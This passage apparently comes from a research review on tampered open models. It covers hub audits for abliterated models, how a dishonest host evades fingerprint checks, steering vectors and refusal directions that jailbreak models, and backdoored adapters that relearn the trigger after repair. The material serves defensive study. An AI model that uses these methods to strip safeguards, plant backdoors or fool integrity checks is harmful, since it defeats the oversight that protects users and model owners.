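Suppose a hub audits 10,000 files and 100 of them have been tampered with. At Hurtado's detection rate of 93 percent and false positive rate of 14 percent, the audit flags 93 tampered files and 1,386 harmless ones, so only about 6 percent of the alarms are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall below 1 percent. The share of correct alarms also depends on how common tampering is, which nobody knows. If a tenth of the files had been tampered with, about 42 percent of the alarms would be correct at Hurtado's rates.

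According to Axelsson, the false alarm rate limits an intrusion detector more than its detection rate does. Studies of people who run power stations and factories suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time. An analyst at the hub in this example would be wrong to trust any single alarm and would probably soon stop reading them.

A pass is more informative than a flag. The audit would pass 8,521 files, of which 7 are tampered with, so a file that passes is less than a tenth as likely to have been tampered with as the average file. The hub can then test the flagged files with Messenger's 20 harmful requests. These took two to three minutes per model, so testing all 1,479 flagged files would take at most about 74 hours on one GPU, if the models are of similar size. Hurtado also intends a flag to prompt a review rather than a rejection.

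At that rate, a hub could run the behavioral test on all 10,000 files in about 500 GPU-hours. The audit therefore helps find abliterated models mainly by providing a different kind of evidence, rather than by saving computing time. That evidence is useful if someone has trained a model to refuse well-known test prompts and answer everything else, a trick Messenger warns about.

### Models on someone else's server

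All these audits require access to the model file. A company that sends its model to a hosting provider may afterward see only the model's answers. It can still record the original model's answers to a set of test inputs, called fingerprints, and check that the server returns the same ones. Researchers have designed fingerprints whose answers change after even small edits to the model, so a few queries can reveal tampering.

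Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, show that this sensitivity can give the fingerprints away. A dishonest provider that recognizes them can answer them with a saved copy of the original and give everyone else the tampered model. Suppose edits change the answers to fingerprints 50 percent of the time and to ordinary inputs 10 percent of the time. The difference, Δ, is 0.4. Hoque and colleagues prove that the best possible detector can tell the two kinds of input apart with a balanced accuracy of at least

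(1 + |Δ|) / 2

which is 0.70 in this case. To reach that figure, the provider only has to run each input through the original and an edited copy and treat a different answer as the sign of a fingerprint. That rule catches half the fingerprints and passes 90 percent of ordinary inputs, and the average is 70 percent.

The actual detectors that Hoque and colleagues tested on five published fingerprinting methods did much better. When the provider knew which method the owner was using, the average AUROC was at least 0.989 for every method. Once the provider filtered out the inputs it recognized, all five methods needed more queries than ordinary inputs would have. A provider that had never seen the method did worse against some of them, and caught only 54 percent of PublicCheck's fingerprints.

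These experiments used image classifiers that return a single label. A language model's answers contain much more information, which may help the owner. But the standard sets of harmful test prompts are public and look nothing like most users' requests, so a dishonest provider could probably recognize those too.

### What hubs do now

A hub doesn't have this problem, because it has the uploaded file and often the publisher's original. It also has plenty of modified models to examine. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) puts the number of abliterated models at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. Messenger cites Benjamin Sokhansanj, who in 2025 counted 8,608 repositories of models with modified safety training. Those models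 complied with 74 to 80 percent of unsafe requests, compared with 19 percent for the originals.

Hugging Face can search for models openly tagged as tampered with, so an audit adds little there. An audit is useful for files whose uploaders hide the tampering or don't know about it. Tampered files are probably rarer among untagged models, so an even smaller share of the audit's alarms would be correct.

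The hub's content policy depends largely on what a model is for, which an audit can't determine. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals "turns a model into an answering machine" and nothing more. The maker of the hacking model that Hugging Face took down still had another abliterated version of the same base model, GLM-5.3, on the site in November. Users must accept conditions before downloading it, and the maker says it refuses only 7.5 percent of harmful requests.

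Hugging Face could do more under its existing rules. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* explains that the company can remove content and suspend accounts, and that users who disagree can file a complaint. According to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*, the company also reserves the right to act against content outside its listed categories when developments in AI create new risks. This right would probably cover a model with hidden tampering.

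Finding such a model is harder. In an older account of its moderation, Hugging Face said it would consider a model's origin, among other factors, and described a button for users to flag content. More recently, its head of communications told Transformer, for the article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, that staff are always looking for content that breaks the rules, including content that users report. User reports work for a model that advertises its purpose, but they are unlikely to expose a backdoored adapter because its users have nothing to report.

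## Is a harmful behavior carried by few directions or many?

A blocklist of directions has a maximum length, unlike a list of virus signatures. A model whose residual stream holds 5,120 numbers has at most 5,120 mutually perpendicular directions, and removing all of them would destroy the model. The blocklist is therefore useful only if a short one is enough and the model or steering vector still works after the defender applies it.

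### What removal leaves behind

Take a vector v of length 1 and a direction r, also of length 1, with a cosine similarity of c. The component of v along r has length c, so by Pythagoras' theorem removing it leaves

squared length left = 1 − c²

If a listed direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the harmful one, removing it leaves 75 percent of the harmful direction's squared length, or 87 percent of its length. At a cosine of 0.1, 99 percent of the squared length remains, and at 0.9, 19 percent remains. Removing a listed direction therefore removes most of the harmful one only if the two are very close.

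To remove k directions at once, the defender first makes them perpendicular to one another, so that no shared part counts twice. This gives vectors b₁ to bₖ, each of length 1. If v has cosines c₁ to cₖ with them, then

v' = v − (v·b₁)b₁ − … − (v·bₖ)bₖ

squared length left = 1 − (c₁² + … + cₖ²)

Three directions at a cosine of 0.5 leave 25 percent, and four leave nothing.

The same formula gives a first estimate of how much removing directions affects the rest of the model. A vector that points in an arbitrary direction loses on average k/d of its squared length, where d is the number of dimensions, so removing five directions out of 5,120 would take away about 0.1 percent. The directions a model uses for its ordinary work can lose more, because they aren't arbitrary and some of them overlap with refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues,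 2025) measured this effect in seven chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Removing the standard refusal direction from the activations lowered scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, by 3.0 to 8.3 points. Removing a direction trained to leave harmless answers unchanged lowered them by 1.8 to 4.4 points. Scores on three other tests changed by less than three points with either direction.

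So removing one direction does slight damage to the model's useful abilities. There is less evidence about removing several, though removing more than one gave worse results in Li and Kasneci's test. If safety has no subspace of its own, as the fine-tuning study *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) concludes, removing each additional direction will probably also remove something useful.

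### Correlation, triggering and removal

Researchers disagree about the number of directions partly because they count different things. Some count the directions that correlate with a behavior, some count those that can trigger it, and some count those one must remove to stop it. Only the last count determines how long a blocklist has to be.

Suppose a toy model's activations are two numbers, x and y, and the model refuses when 0.6x + 0.8y is more than 2. A harmful prompt gives (2,2), for a total of 2.8, so the model refuses. An attacker can make it comply by adding the steering vector (−2,0), which lowers the total to 1.6, or (0,−2), which lowers it to 1.2. These two vectors are perpendicular, and infinitely many others would also work, but all of them work only by lowering the activations' component along the single direction (0.6, 0.8). A defender can therefore block every such attack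 by removing the component along that direction from any steering vector.

Now suppose the model refuses only when x and y are both above 1. The same two vectors also make this model comply, but here the defender has to block both directions. An experiment that only counts the vectors that trigger compliance can't distinguish these two models. Correlation is even weaker evidence, because a direction can correlate with refusal without affecting it.

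### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues provide the best evidence that refusal uses more than one direction. They searched for directions using gradient descent, the method used to train the models, instead of averaging activations. Adding more of a direction had to make the model refuse more, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

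They then searched for whole regions of such directions. A refusal cone consists of every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b's are perpendicular directions and the λ's are zero or positive, but not all zero. Negative values are excluded because −b pushes against refusal. Every direction in the cone has to have both properties, so a cone of two or more dimensions contains infinitely many refusal directions. To check this, Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions from each cone and removed them one at a time. They found working cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. The worst directions became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, this happened at five dimensions.

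Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed a refusal direction perpendicular to the standard one, the standard direction also became weaker in later layers, and removing the standard direction weakened the other one too. They therefore defined two directions as representationally independent only if removing either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer. In practice, they penalized changes in this cosine across the first 90 percent of the layers.

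They found several directions that were nearly independent of the standard refusal direction and of one another. Each worked less well than the one before but clearly better than a random direction. Prompts can affect these directions, so they aren't just artifacts of the search. Optimized gibberish that suppressed the first independent direction jailbroke the model 36 percent of the time, about as often as removing that direction did.

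On the small Gemma 2 model, each additional independent direction removed raised the attack success rate. With four or more removed, the rate exceeded that for the standard direction, and further gains were small. Combining standard directions from different layers brought no such improvement.

This result is a problem for a blocklist that contains only the standard direction, because an attacker can remove refusal just as thoroughly while leaving that direction nearly untouched. It also seems to conflict with the failure of the attacker whose steering vector had to stay away from the refusal direction. But that attacker could only swap words, while Wollschläger and colleagues searched over the direction's numerical values directly and rewarded compliance.

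Four or five directions would still make a short blocklist, but the experiment doesn't show that there are no others. Wollschläger and colleagues say they can't rule out other regions that control refusal. All their searches used the same target answers, which may have led them to similar directions. Independence also doesn't prove that the directions work through separate mechanisms. In both toy models above, removing x leaves y unchanged, even though x and y act through the same sum in one of them.

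### Other ways to find several directions

The standard method averages the activations from all the harmful prompts, so it can find only one direction at a given place in the model. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) replaces that average with a self-organizing map, a grid of points fitted to the same activations. Each training step picks an activation at random and moves the nearest point and its grid neighbors toward it. After many steps, different points represent different clusters of harmful prompts. Subtracting the average activation for harmless prompts from each point gives a set of directions. A map with a single point gives the standard difference in means. The paper concludes that removing several of these directions suppresses refusal better than removing one.

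Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to refuse jailbreaks and studied how its activations shifted. One dominant direction in these shifts governed refusal. Several smaller ones, perpendicular to it, represented features such as role-playing and hypothetical stories, which people often use to disguise harmful requests. The smaller directions strengthened or weakened the dominant one. Removing certain words from a harmful prompt could weaken these smaller directions enough for the prompt to get past the safety training.

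On this account, refusal has several inputs and one main output. A defender who guards only the output might still block attacks made through the inputs, if they can intervene late enough in the model. Cleaning a steering vector is harder, because the user adds it at one layer and it may affect the dominant direction only in later layers.

### Random directions

The number of directions that can make a model comply with harmful requests may be practically unlimited. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families along random directions. This raised the rate of harmful compliance from zero to between 2 and 27 percent, depending on the model and the prompt. In the main test, they tried 1,000 random vectors on each of 100 harmful requests. Llama3-8B complied 17 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 10 percent. They counted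 incoherent answers as safe, so gibberish that mentioned something harmful didn't inflate these figures.

Removing the refusal direction from a random vector would hardly change it. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama3-8B, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given direction, so removing that direction leaves more than 99.9 percent of the vector's squared length. A defender can't list random directions either.

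However, the vectors were very strong. In the main test, they were 1.5 times as long as an average activation in Qwen and twice as long in Llama. Adding so much noise may simply disrupt the computation that leads to refusal. If so, limiting the strength of steering vectors would be a better defense than listing more directions.

A strength limit might not be enough to make useful vectors safe. Korznikov and colleagues also tested directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each direction represents one recognizable concept. Of the 1,000 directions tested, 668 made the model comply with at least five of the 100 harmful requests. The most effective direction, which represented "brand identity", worked on 49. It also produced harmful answers to two sample requests through a commercial steering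 service at its default settings.

Most successful vectors worked on only a few requests, but one result from Korznikov and colleagues suggests a common mechanism. They averaged 20 random vectors that had each made a model explain how to build a bomb, and the average worked about four times as often on other requests as a random vector did. In Falcon3-7B, compliance rose from 5.7 to 63.4 percent. In Qwen2.5-32B, however, averaging made the attack less effective.

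Averaging the vectors preserves the components they share and cancels the rest. If each of the 20 had a cosine of 0.03 with one common direction and they were otherwise unrelated, their average would have a cosine of about 0.13 with that direction. A weak component shared by most of the successful vectors could therefore explain why the average generalizes so well. Korznikov and colleagues didn't test whether that component was the refusal direction. This would be easy to test and would show whether a large and varied set of attacks depends on a direction that a defender could list.

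### Eight hundred ways to make a model write code

The forum post *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (Jacob G-W, 2024) raised the same puzzle for a harmless behavior. It started with a vector that, when added at layer 8, made a small Qwen model answer in Python. When asked how to build a bomb, the steered model defined a Python class called Bomb. An optimizer then searched repeatedly for a new vector that produced the same activations at layer 16 but was perpendicular to the original and to all those already found. About 800 of these vectors still made the model write code. Later ones mostly produced refusals or jailbreaks, and the optimizer found no more after 1,558. A jailbreak vector also had many near-equivalents.

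The model's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so a defender who blocked 800 directions would remove 39 percent of an arbitrary vector's squared length. Whether the defender would need to block all 800 depends on why there are so many.

Jacob G-W suggested that the model may store many copies of common concepts so that it can use the one that interferes least with whatever else it is representing. If so, a blocklist would be hopeless for common behaviors, though Jacob G-W doubted that a model would need 800 copies. Another suggestion was that the vectors are adversarial, exploiting activations the model never produces in normal use. The new vectors had to have a length of about 20, compared with 7 for the original, and they stopped working when shortened to 7. But they also worked on prompts the optimizer hadn't used, which is less typical of adversarial vectors.

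Readers of the post offered the simpler explanation that all the vectors contain a little of one true "code" direction. The squared cosines of 800 perpendicular vectors with that direction can't add up to more than 1, so a typical cosine is at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. At that cosine, a vector of length 20 pushes the activations 0.7 along the shared direction, as far as the original vector, with length 7, would push them at a cosine of 0.1. This explanation fits the need for longer vectors. It also fits a follow-up test in which averages of the vectors, scaled up to offset the shrinking from averaging, again made the model write code.

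Another reader pointed out that the layers between 8 and 16 are nonlinear and can turn perpendicular inputs into nearly identical outputs. The activations at layer 16 were very similar for the different code vectors and much less similar for random vectors. This similarity is partly by design, because the optimizer was set up to match those activations. But it suggests that a defender might need to remove far fewer directions at layer 16 than at layer 8.

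Removing one direction would disable all 800 vectors if the shared-direction explanation is right, but almost none if the model stores hundreds of copies.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

The main evidence for few directions is that different refusal directions behave alike. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Some concern safety, such as refusals of hate speech or help with crimes. Others concern requests the model can't fulfill, such as those that lack information or treat the model as a person.

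In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, two of these refusal directions typically had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6. By the residual formula, removing one would leave 64 to 84 percent of the other's squared length. The directions for hate speech and crime were closer, with a cosine of 0.92, while the direction for incomplete requests was almost perpendicular to the one for harmless prompts that sound unsafe. Recomputing the direction for one kind of refusal from different prompts usually gave a cosine of at least 0.95, so sampling noise doesn't explain these differences.

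Nevertheless, adding any of the directions had much the same effect. At the lowest strength tested on Gemma, the model refused 89 to 97 percent of the prompts it should refuse and 20 to 29 percent of the harmless ones, whichever direction Joad and colleagues used. At the highest strength it refused nearly everything, so the close agreement there is weak evidence that the directions are alike. At intermediate strengths some directions caused many more false refusals than others. The style of refusal differed most consistently. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals that described Gemma as only an AI, while the direction for crimes mostly produced refusals on moral or safety grounds.

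Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for the reason. For each kind of refusal, they ranked the dictionary entries by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Of the top 1,000 entries for each kind, between 878 and 893 appeared in all 11 lists, depending on the layer. The remaining entries were tied to particular subjects or styles, such as legal disclaimers. This suggests that the kinds of refusal share a core set of entries and that each also has some specialized ones. The overlap may look larger than it is, because most kinds were compared against the same pool of harmless prompts.

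Other steering results fit the idea of a common route. Li and colleagues found that lost safety correlates with overlap with the refusal direction. In one of their tests, steering the 14-billion-parameter Qwen toward "self-awareness" raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4 to 42 percent, and to 80 percent with simple jailbreaks added. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that harmless steering vectors move the activations for harmful prompts toward the region that harmless prompts usually occupy. The vectors also make the model less likely to begin with a refusal, and its first few words largely determine whether it complies.

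A direction can reliably trigger refusal even if refusal doesn't depend on it. Adding the hate-speech direction made Gemma refuse every prompt in the test, but removing it stopped only 0.4 percent of the refusals. Across all 11 directions, removal stopped between 0 and 14 percent of refusals in Gemma and between 14 and 39 percent in Llama.

Better-chosen prompts produced much more effective directions. The best single direction for each model stopped between 69.5 and 87.1 percent of refusals. Five simple mixtures of all 11 kinds of prompt averaged only 35 to 46 percent, depending on the model, so the improvement didn't come from mixing. In Gemma, a direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in one dataset stopped 1.8 percent of refusals. A direction from the same number of prompts in the same dataset, filtered differently, stopped 75.8 percent. A direction may therefore fail because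 it was poorly estimated, not because the behavior has many directions.

Removing the best single direction from Gemma stopped 97 percent of its safety refusals, so an attacker can disable most of the model's own protection by removing only one direction. A defender may still need to guard more than one. In the toy model, refusal requires both x and y, so removing either ends refusal and the defender has to protect both.

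### The experiment that would decide

The table shows which quantity each study measured. In most of the studies, "removal" means taking a direction out of the model to stop it from refusing, which is what an attacker would do. Only Li and colleagues removed a direction from the steering vectors, as a defender would, and they removed just one.

| Study | Correlation | Triggering | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
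| Pan and colleagues | one dominant direction, several smaller | smaller ones influence the dominant one | not measured |
| *SOM Directions are Better than One* | several, from clusters of harmful prompts | not measured | several work better than one |
| Wollschläger and colleagues | not the aim | cones of up to five dimensions | four independent directions beat the standard one in one model |
| Korznikov and colleagues | not measured | random directions work 2 to 27% of the time | not measured |
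| Jacob G-W | not measured | about 800 for writing code | not measured |
| Joad and colleagues | 11 distinct directions | all 11 cause refusal | one well-chosen direction stops most refusals |
| Li and colleagues | safety loss tracks one direction | many ordinary vectors weaken refusal | one direction accounts for part of the harm |

The evidence clearly shows that many directions can trigger compliance and that a blocklist with only the standard refusal direction is too short. It leaves open whether five or ten entries would be enough, or whether an attacker would always find another direction that works.

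An experiment could settle this for steering vectors. The defender starts with a blocklist containing the standard refusal direction. An optimizer searches for the vector that most increases harmful compliance while staying perpendicular to everything on the list. The vector must also be no longer than an ordinary steering vector and must still produce its advertised trait. The defender adds the harmful direction found to the list, and the search starts again. After each round, the researchers measure attack success on new prompts and how well legitimate steering vectors work once the whole list has been projected out of them.

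If attack success falls to the level of a clean vector after a few rounds, and legitimate vectors still work, the blocklist can be completed. If attack success stays high until the blocklist also ruins the legitimate vectors, the comparison with antivirus signatures holds. Blocklists of random directions would serve as a control, and repeating the search from different starting points would help guard against mistaking a stuck optimizer for a safe model.

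The parts of this experiment already exist. Wollschläger and colleagues search repeatedly for directions independent of earlier ones, and Aidakhmetov and colleagues test whether a constrained vector keeps its advertised trait. No study in the table combines them. The number of directions may also differ between models and between behaviors, so a short list of directions for refusal wouldn't guarantee a short list for a vector that secretly promotes a brand.

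## Does removing a direction erase the behavior or only suppress it?

Even a complete list of harmful directions would be of limited use if the behavior came back after a little more training. This is hardly a concern for a cleaned steering vector, which users add unchanged, but people often keep training the models and adapters they download. One way to test a repair is to teach the model the bad behavior again and see whether this takes as much training as it would with a clean model. If it takes less, the repair has not fully erased the behavior.

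### Projecting a backdoor out of an adapter

Fu and Gao ran this test on backdoored adapters in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*. They trained their main adapter on 1,000 ordinary technical requests and 50 poisoned ones, in which a trigger phrase led to a command that downloads and runs a stranger's program.

An adapter changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices (times a constant, omitted here):

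ΔW = BA

A reduces the incoming activation to eight numbers, and B turns those numbers into a change in the output. In the smallest model, a Qwen with 0.5 billion parameters, the adapter has 168 of these pairs, called modules.

To find the direction the backdoor uses, the defender runs 12 ordinary requests with and without an added phrase, and repeats this for six phrases. For each module and each pair of runs, the defender computes

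δ = BA(z with the phrase − z without it)

where z is the module's average input. This gives 72 differences per module. A singular value decomposition finds the direction u along which they vary most, and the defender removes it from B:

B′ = B − u(uᵀB)

The adapter can then no longer write anything along u in that module. This edit cut attack success from 60.4 percent to zero on 240 prompts, which paired each of the 12 requests with the trigger and with 19 other phrases. On 1,000 prompts with new requests, attack success fell from 70.3 percent to zero. The edit also worked on Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters and on an InternLM model. It failed on Spark-X2.6-4B, where attack success fell only from 17.5 to 16.2 percent. That model's adapter spread the backdoor over all eight of its numbers, and Fu and Gao had to shrink the whole adapter to 30 percent of its size to stop the attack.

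A defender can't store one "backdoor direction" and reuse it, even within a single adapter, because each module needs its own. When Fu and Gao used one shared direction for all modules with the same output size, attack success fell only to 24.2 percent. The shared directions had cosines of only 0.08 to 0.14 with the modules' own directions, so removing them left at least 98 percent of the squared length of each module's own direction.

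However, the defender doesn't need to know the trigger. Polite phrases such as "thank you" also reduced attack success to zero, even in an adapter with three different triggers. This works because B amplifies some directions more than others, so almost any change in the input comes out mostly along B's strongest direction, which the backdoor also relied on. Polite phrases were less effective when the trigger wasn't an added phrase. Attacks still worked 8.3 percent of the time when the trigger was a clause at the start or in the middle of the request, and 54.2 percent of the time when it was a particular sentence structure.

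However, the procedure also removes the strongest direction of a clean adapter. When Fu and Gao applied it to an adapter trained to give short answers, the average answer grew from 56 characters to 119, most of the way back to the base model's 141. They recommend checking an adapter's behavior before editing it, so in practice the procedure depends on behavioral monitoring.

Comparing the suspect model with a clean one can reduce this damage. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, studied models that read images as well as text. Their defender briefly trains the original model on 64 clean examples to see which directions ordinary training changes, then removes the main directions in the suspect model's weight change that lie more than 50 degrees from these. This reduced the success rate of six kinds of backdoor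 to zero on two models and two tasks, and largely preserved the performance of clean models. When Yang and colleagues instead kept only the suspicious directions of the weight change, the attack rarely worked, so the backdoor also depended on directions that the defense leaves in place.

### Five examples bring the attack back

To see what remained after their own repair, Fu and Gao merged the repaired adapter into the base model, attached a blank adapter and trained it on five poisoned examples. An epoch is one pass through the examples. The table gives the percentage of 12 test prompts on which the attack then worked.

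| Starting model | Before retraining | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean base model | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Repaired, one direction removed per module | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Adapter switched off (B set to zero) | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Two-sided removal, six directions | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Two-sided removal plus parts of a clean adapter | 0 | 0 | 25 | 100 |
| Clean adapter, 1,000 examples | 0 | 0 | 41.7 | 100 |

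The repaired model relearned the attack in one epoch, while the clean model needed two, so the repair had suppressed the backdoor without fully erasing it. But the difference is only one epoch. By the second, the clean model was just as compromised, so a 100 percent success rate at that point can't be used to measure what the repair left behind.

After most of the other single-round edits that Fu and Gao tried, the behavior also rebounded to between 91.7 and 100 percent in the first epoch. These edits included older pruning methods and a projection by Li and Kim that edits both sides of the weight change. Removing one direction from both A and B did better, at 48.7 percent in a larger test with 50 prompts and three random seeds.

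Two of the defenses in this comparison differ from their published versions. Huo and colleagues designed LoRA-Patch to steer activations while the model runs, but Fu and Gao turned it into a permanent edit of B. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) designed NEEDLE, described in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, for a model's full weights and for triggers the defender already knows. They found that removing the backdoor direction alone made a model answer more harmful requests, because that direction overlaps with refusal. NEEDLE therefore protects four refusal directions, but its formula still removes the whole backdoor component.

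Fu and Gao's version instead protects the direction that the adapter uses most on ordinary requests. This leaves an average of 55 percent of the backdoor direction's squared length in place, and the attack still worked on 7 of 12 prompts before any retraining, so their results are weak evidence about how either published defense would hold up.

### Why the backdoor returns

During training, the adjustment to B depends on the error in the module's output, g, and on the eight numbers that A passes to B, Az. Along the removed direction u, the gradient is proportional to

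average of (u·g)(Az)

over the poisoned examples. The defender edited B but left A alone, so A still responds to the trigger. The output also has an error along u, because the model no longer produces the attacker's command. As long as the two factors don't cancel out across the examples, the first training step starts writing along u again. Fu and Gao found this in all 168 modules. On average, the removed direction received 31 times as much of the gradient's squared length as a random direction would.

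This formula applies when someone continues to train the repaired adapter itself. In the rebound tests, merging had already combined A and B into one weight change, so the fast relearning must have come from what the repair left in that change. Removing one direction had left 58 percent of the length of the trigger difference.

Fu and Gao tested this explanation by removing further directions from both A and B, one pair per round. After three rounds, 28 percent of the difference remained and the attack worked 75 percent of the time after one epoch of retraining. After six rounds, 12 percent remained and the attack didn't work at all. Randomly rotating the directions in the poisoned adapter also reduced first-epoch success to zero while keeping the weight change the same size, so the size of the change was not what mattered.

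### Removing both sides

Their two-sided method removes six of the eight directions at once. If the columns of U are the output directions and those of Q the input directions, the edit is

B′ = B − UUᵀB

A′ = A − AQQᵀ

The first line limits what the adapter can write, and the second limits what it can detect in its input. In the larger test, the attack again never worked after one epoch and always worked after two, as with a clean base model. This repair therefore erased the backdoor, as judged by the relearning test.

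But switching off the adapter gave the same result, and the two-sided repair comes fairly close to switching it off. The repair shortened B by about two-thirds. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a set of reference answers, was 24.1 with the repaired adapter and 24.6 with no adapter. The repair also failed to prevent the first-epoch rebound on InternLM, where the attack returned to 100 percent.

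Fu and Gao filled the six places left empty by the removal with parts of a clean adapter. This improved perplexity to 6.5 and slowed relearning, with 43 percent success after two epochs in the larger test. But the clean adapter alone did about as well, at 42 percent, so most of the resistance came from the clean parts they added. A defender who already has a clean adapter for the same task could use it instead.

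### Who can retrain the model

The backdoor rebounds only if someone trains the repaired model on poisoned examples. A company that runs the model on its own servers can prevent outsiders from doing this. Someone with a private copy can do it, but they could also poison the clean base model with one more pass over five examples. The residue matters more to a company that keeps fine-tuning a repaired model on unchecked data, because a few poisoned examples could revive the backdoor sooner.

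Fu and Gao retrained only on poisoned examples, so they didn't show whether harmless training can bring a backdoor back. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) suppressed bad behavior by further training instead of projection, then retrained the models on either the original bad data or 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. One set of models had cheated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and another had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code.

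Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers often suppressed the behavior only shallowly, and the behavior came back easily, even when fine-tuning appeared to work at first. On the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model, the hint changed a correct answer to the planted wrong one 70.3 percent of the time before fine-tuning and 5.9 percent afterward.

He and colleagues propose PEARL, which starts the model partway through a bad answer and rewards it for recovering. PEARL reduced the rate to 2.0 percent, and in most settings the behavior returned less than with the other methods. On a smaller Qwen model with the hint trigger, however, ordinary fine-tuning held up better against heavy retraining on the original data. Shallow suppression is therefore a problem for repairs in general, not only for projecting out a direction.

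### Finding where refusal happens and defending it there

A defender who controls training can try to prevent the damage by locking the part of the model responsible for refusal. Lee and colleagues tested this in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* on six models from four families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples reduced the refusal rate on harmful requests from at least 91 percent to at most 6 percent.

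To locate the damage, they ran the original and tampered models side by side and copied the original's activations at one layer into the tampered model, for every token. Copying at an early layer had no effect, but past a certain depth it restored refusal almost completely. In Llama-3.1-8B, that depth was layer 15 of 32.

They then froze every layer up to about that depth (the first 18 layers in Llama) and repeated the attack on the remaining layers. Refusal still fell to 3 percent or less on all six models. When they searched the frozen Llama models for the damage again, refusal returned only from layer 27 or 28, so the attack had disabled it in a different way. Training only the last layer cut refusal to 13 percent or less on four of the six models, but reduced it much less on the two OLMo models.

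These refusal rates somewhat understate how well freezing worked. Some answers contained no standard refusal phrase but repeated the request and added that it was illegal. With freezing, a guard model rated the answers of all six models less harmful. On the 13-billion-parameter OLMo, it rated 23 to 63 percent of answers unsafe with freezing, compared with 89 to 95 percent without it.

Freezing also worked against small amounts of harmful data. With five harmful examples, frozen Llama models still refused at least 91 percent of harmful requests, while unfrozen ones refused at most 5 percent. When 5 of 100 training examples were harmful and the rest ordinary, the frozen models refused 74 to 92 percent and still learned the ordinary task. With 15 harmful examples, refusal fell to between 8 and 14 percent. A company that fine-tunes models for customers could use freezing to limit the harm from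 accidental contamination, but not to stop a customer who chooses the data. Freezing offers no protection once an attacker has the weights, because the attacker can unfreeze them.

Other experiments also show that the place where a behavior can be restored is not always the right place to defend. Lee and colleagues cite Hase and colleagues, who found that the layer that appeared to store a fact in a language model was not the best one to edit. *Representational Inertia* (2026) reports that copying a clean model's activations into a backdoored one suppressed two backdoors, but only when done in the deeper half of the layers. In one of Fu and Gao's tests, projecting the backdoor out of the last third of the layers stopped the attack, while doing so in only the first third raised its success rate from 60.4 to 68.8 percent.

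### Removing the strongest parts of a weight change

Lee and colleagues also tried to repair models after an attack. Like WeightWatch, their method splits the weight change into pieces of different strengths. Removing the two strongest pieces from each matrix restored refusal to between 76 and 100 percent on four models, using 5 to 100 harmful examples. Removing two random pieces never raised refusal above 26 percent, but the random pieces contained less of the change, so the comparison is not quite fair.

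The repair was fragile even when the attacker didn't know about it. On Llama, it restored 99 percent of the original refusal rate when the harmful training changed only the attention matrices. It restored 74 percent when training changed all seven kinds of matrix, and 35 percent with eight epochs instead of three. An attacker who knew about the repair could spread the change more evenly over many pieces. The two strongest pieces then held only 15 percent of the change's squared size, compared with about 60 percent in an ordinary attack, and removing them restored no refusal.

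Such an evenly spread change is easy to recognize, because none of 75 harmless Llama adapters showed one. But a detector based on this caught only 3 of the 14 cases in which the repair failed. Ten of the 11 it missed were ordinary harmful fine-tunes that weren't designed to evade the repair.

Safe LoRA takes a different approach and keeps the parts of a weight change that agree with the model's original alignment training. For each matrix, the version that Lee and colleagues tested starts from

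V = aligned weights − weights before alignment

and replaces the suspect change D with

D′ = (VVᵀ/σ₁²)D

where σ₁ is the strength of V's strongest piece. Anything in D along that piece's output direction passes through unchanged. A direction that alignment changed half as strongly keeps a quarter of its component, and one that alignment didn't change disappears.

This operation also shrinks the weight change to between 8 and 17 percent of its original size. To separate the two effects, Lee and colleagues shrank each change by the same amount without altering its direction. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the repaired Llama models refused.

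| Attack | Safe LoRA-style projection | Equal shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all seven kinds of matrix | 88 to 96 | 48 to 78 |
| Ordinary, attention matrices only | 80 to 94 | 28 to 70 |
| Adaptive, change spread evenly | 94 to 98 | 94 to 98 |
| Adaptive, strongest pieces removed during training | 92 to 94 | 92 to 94 |

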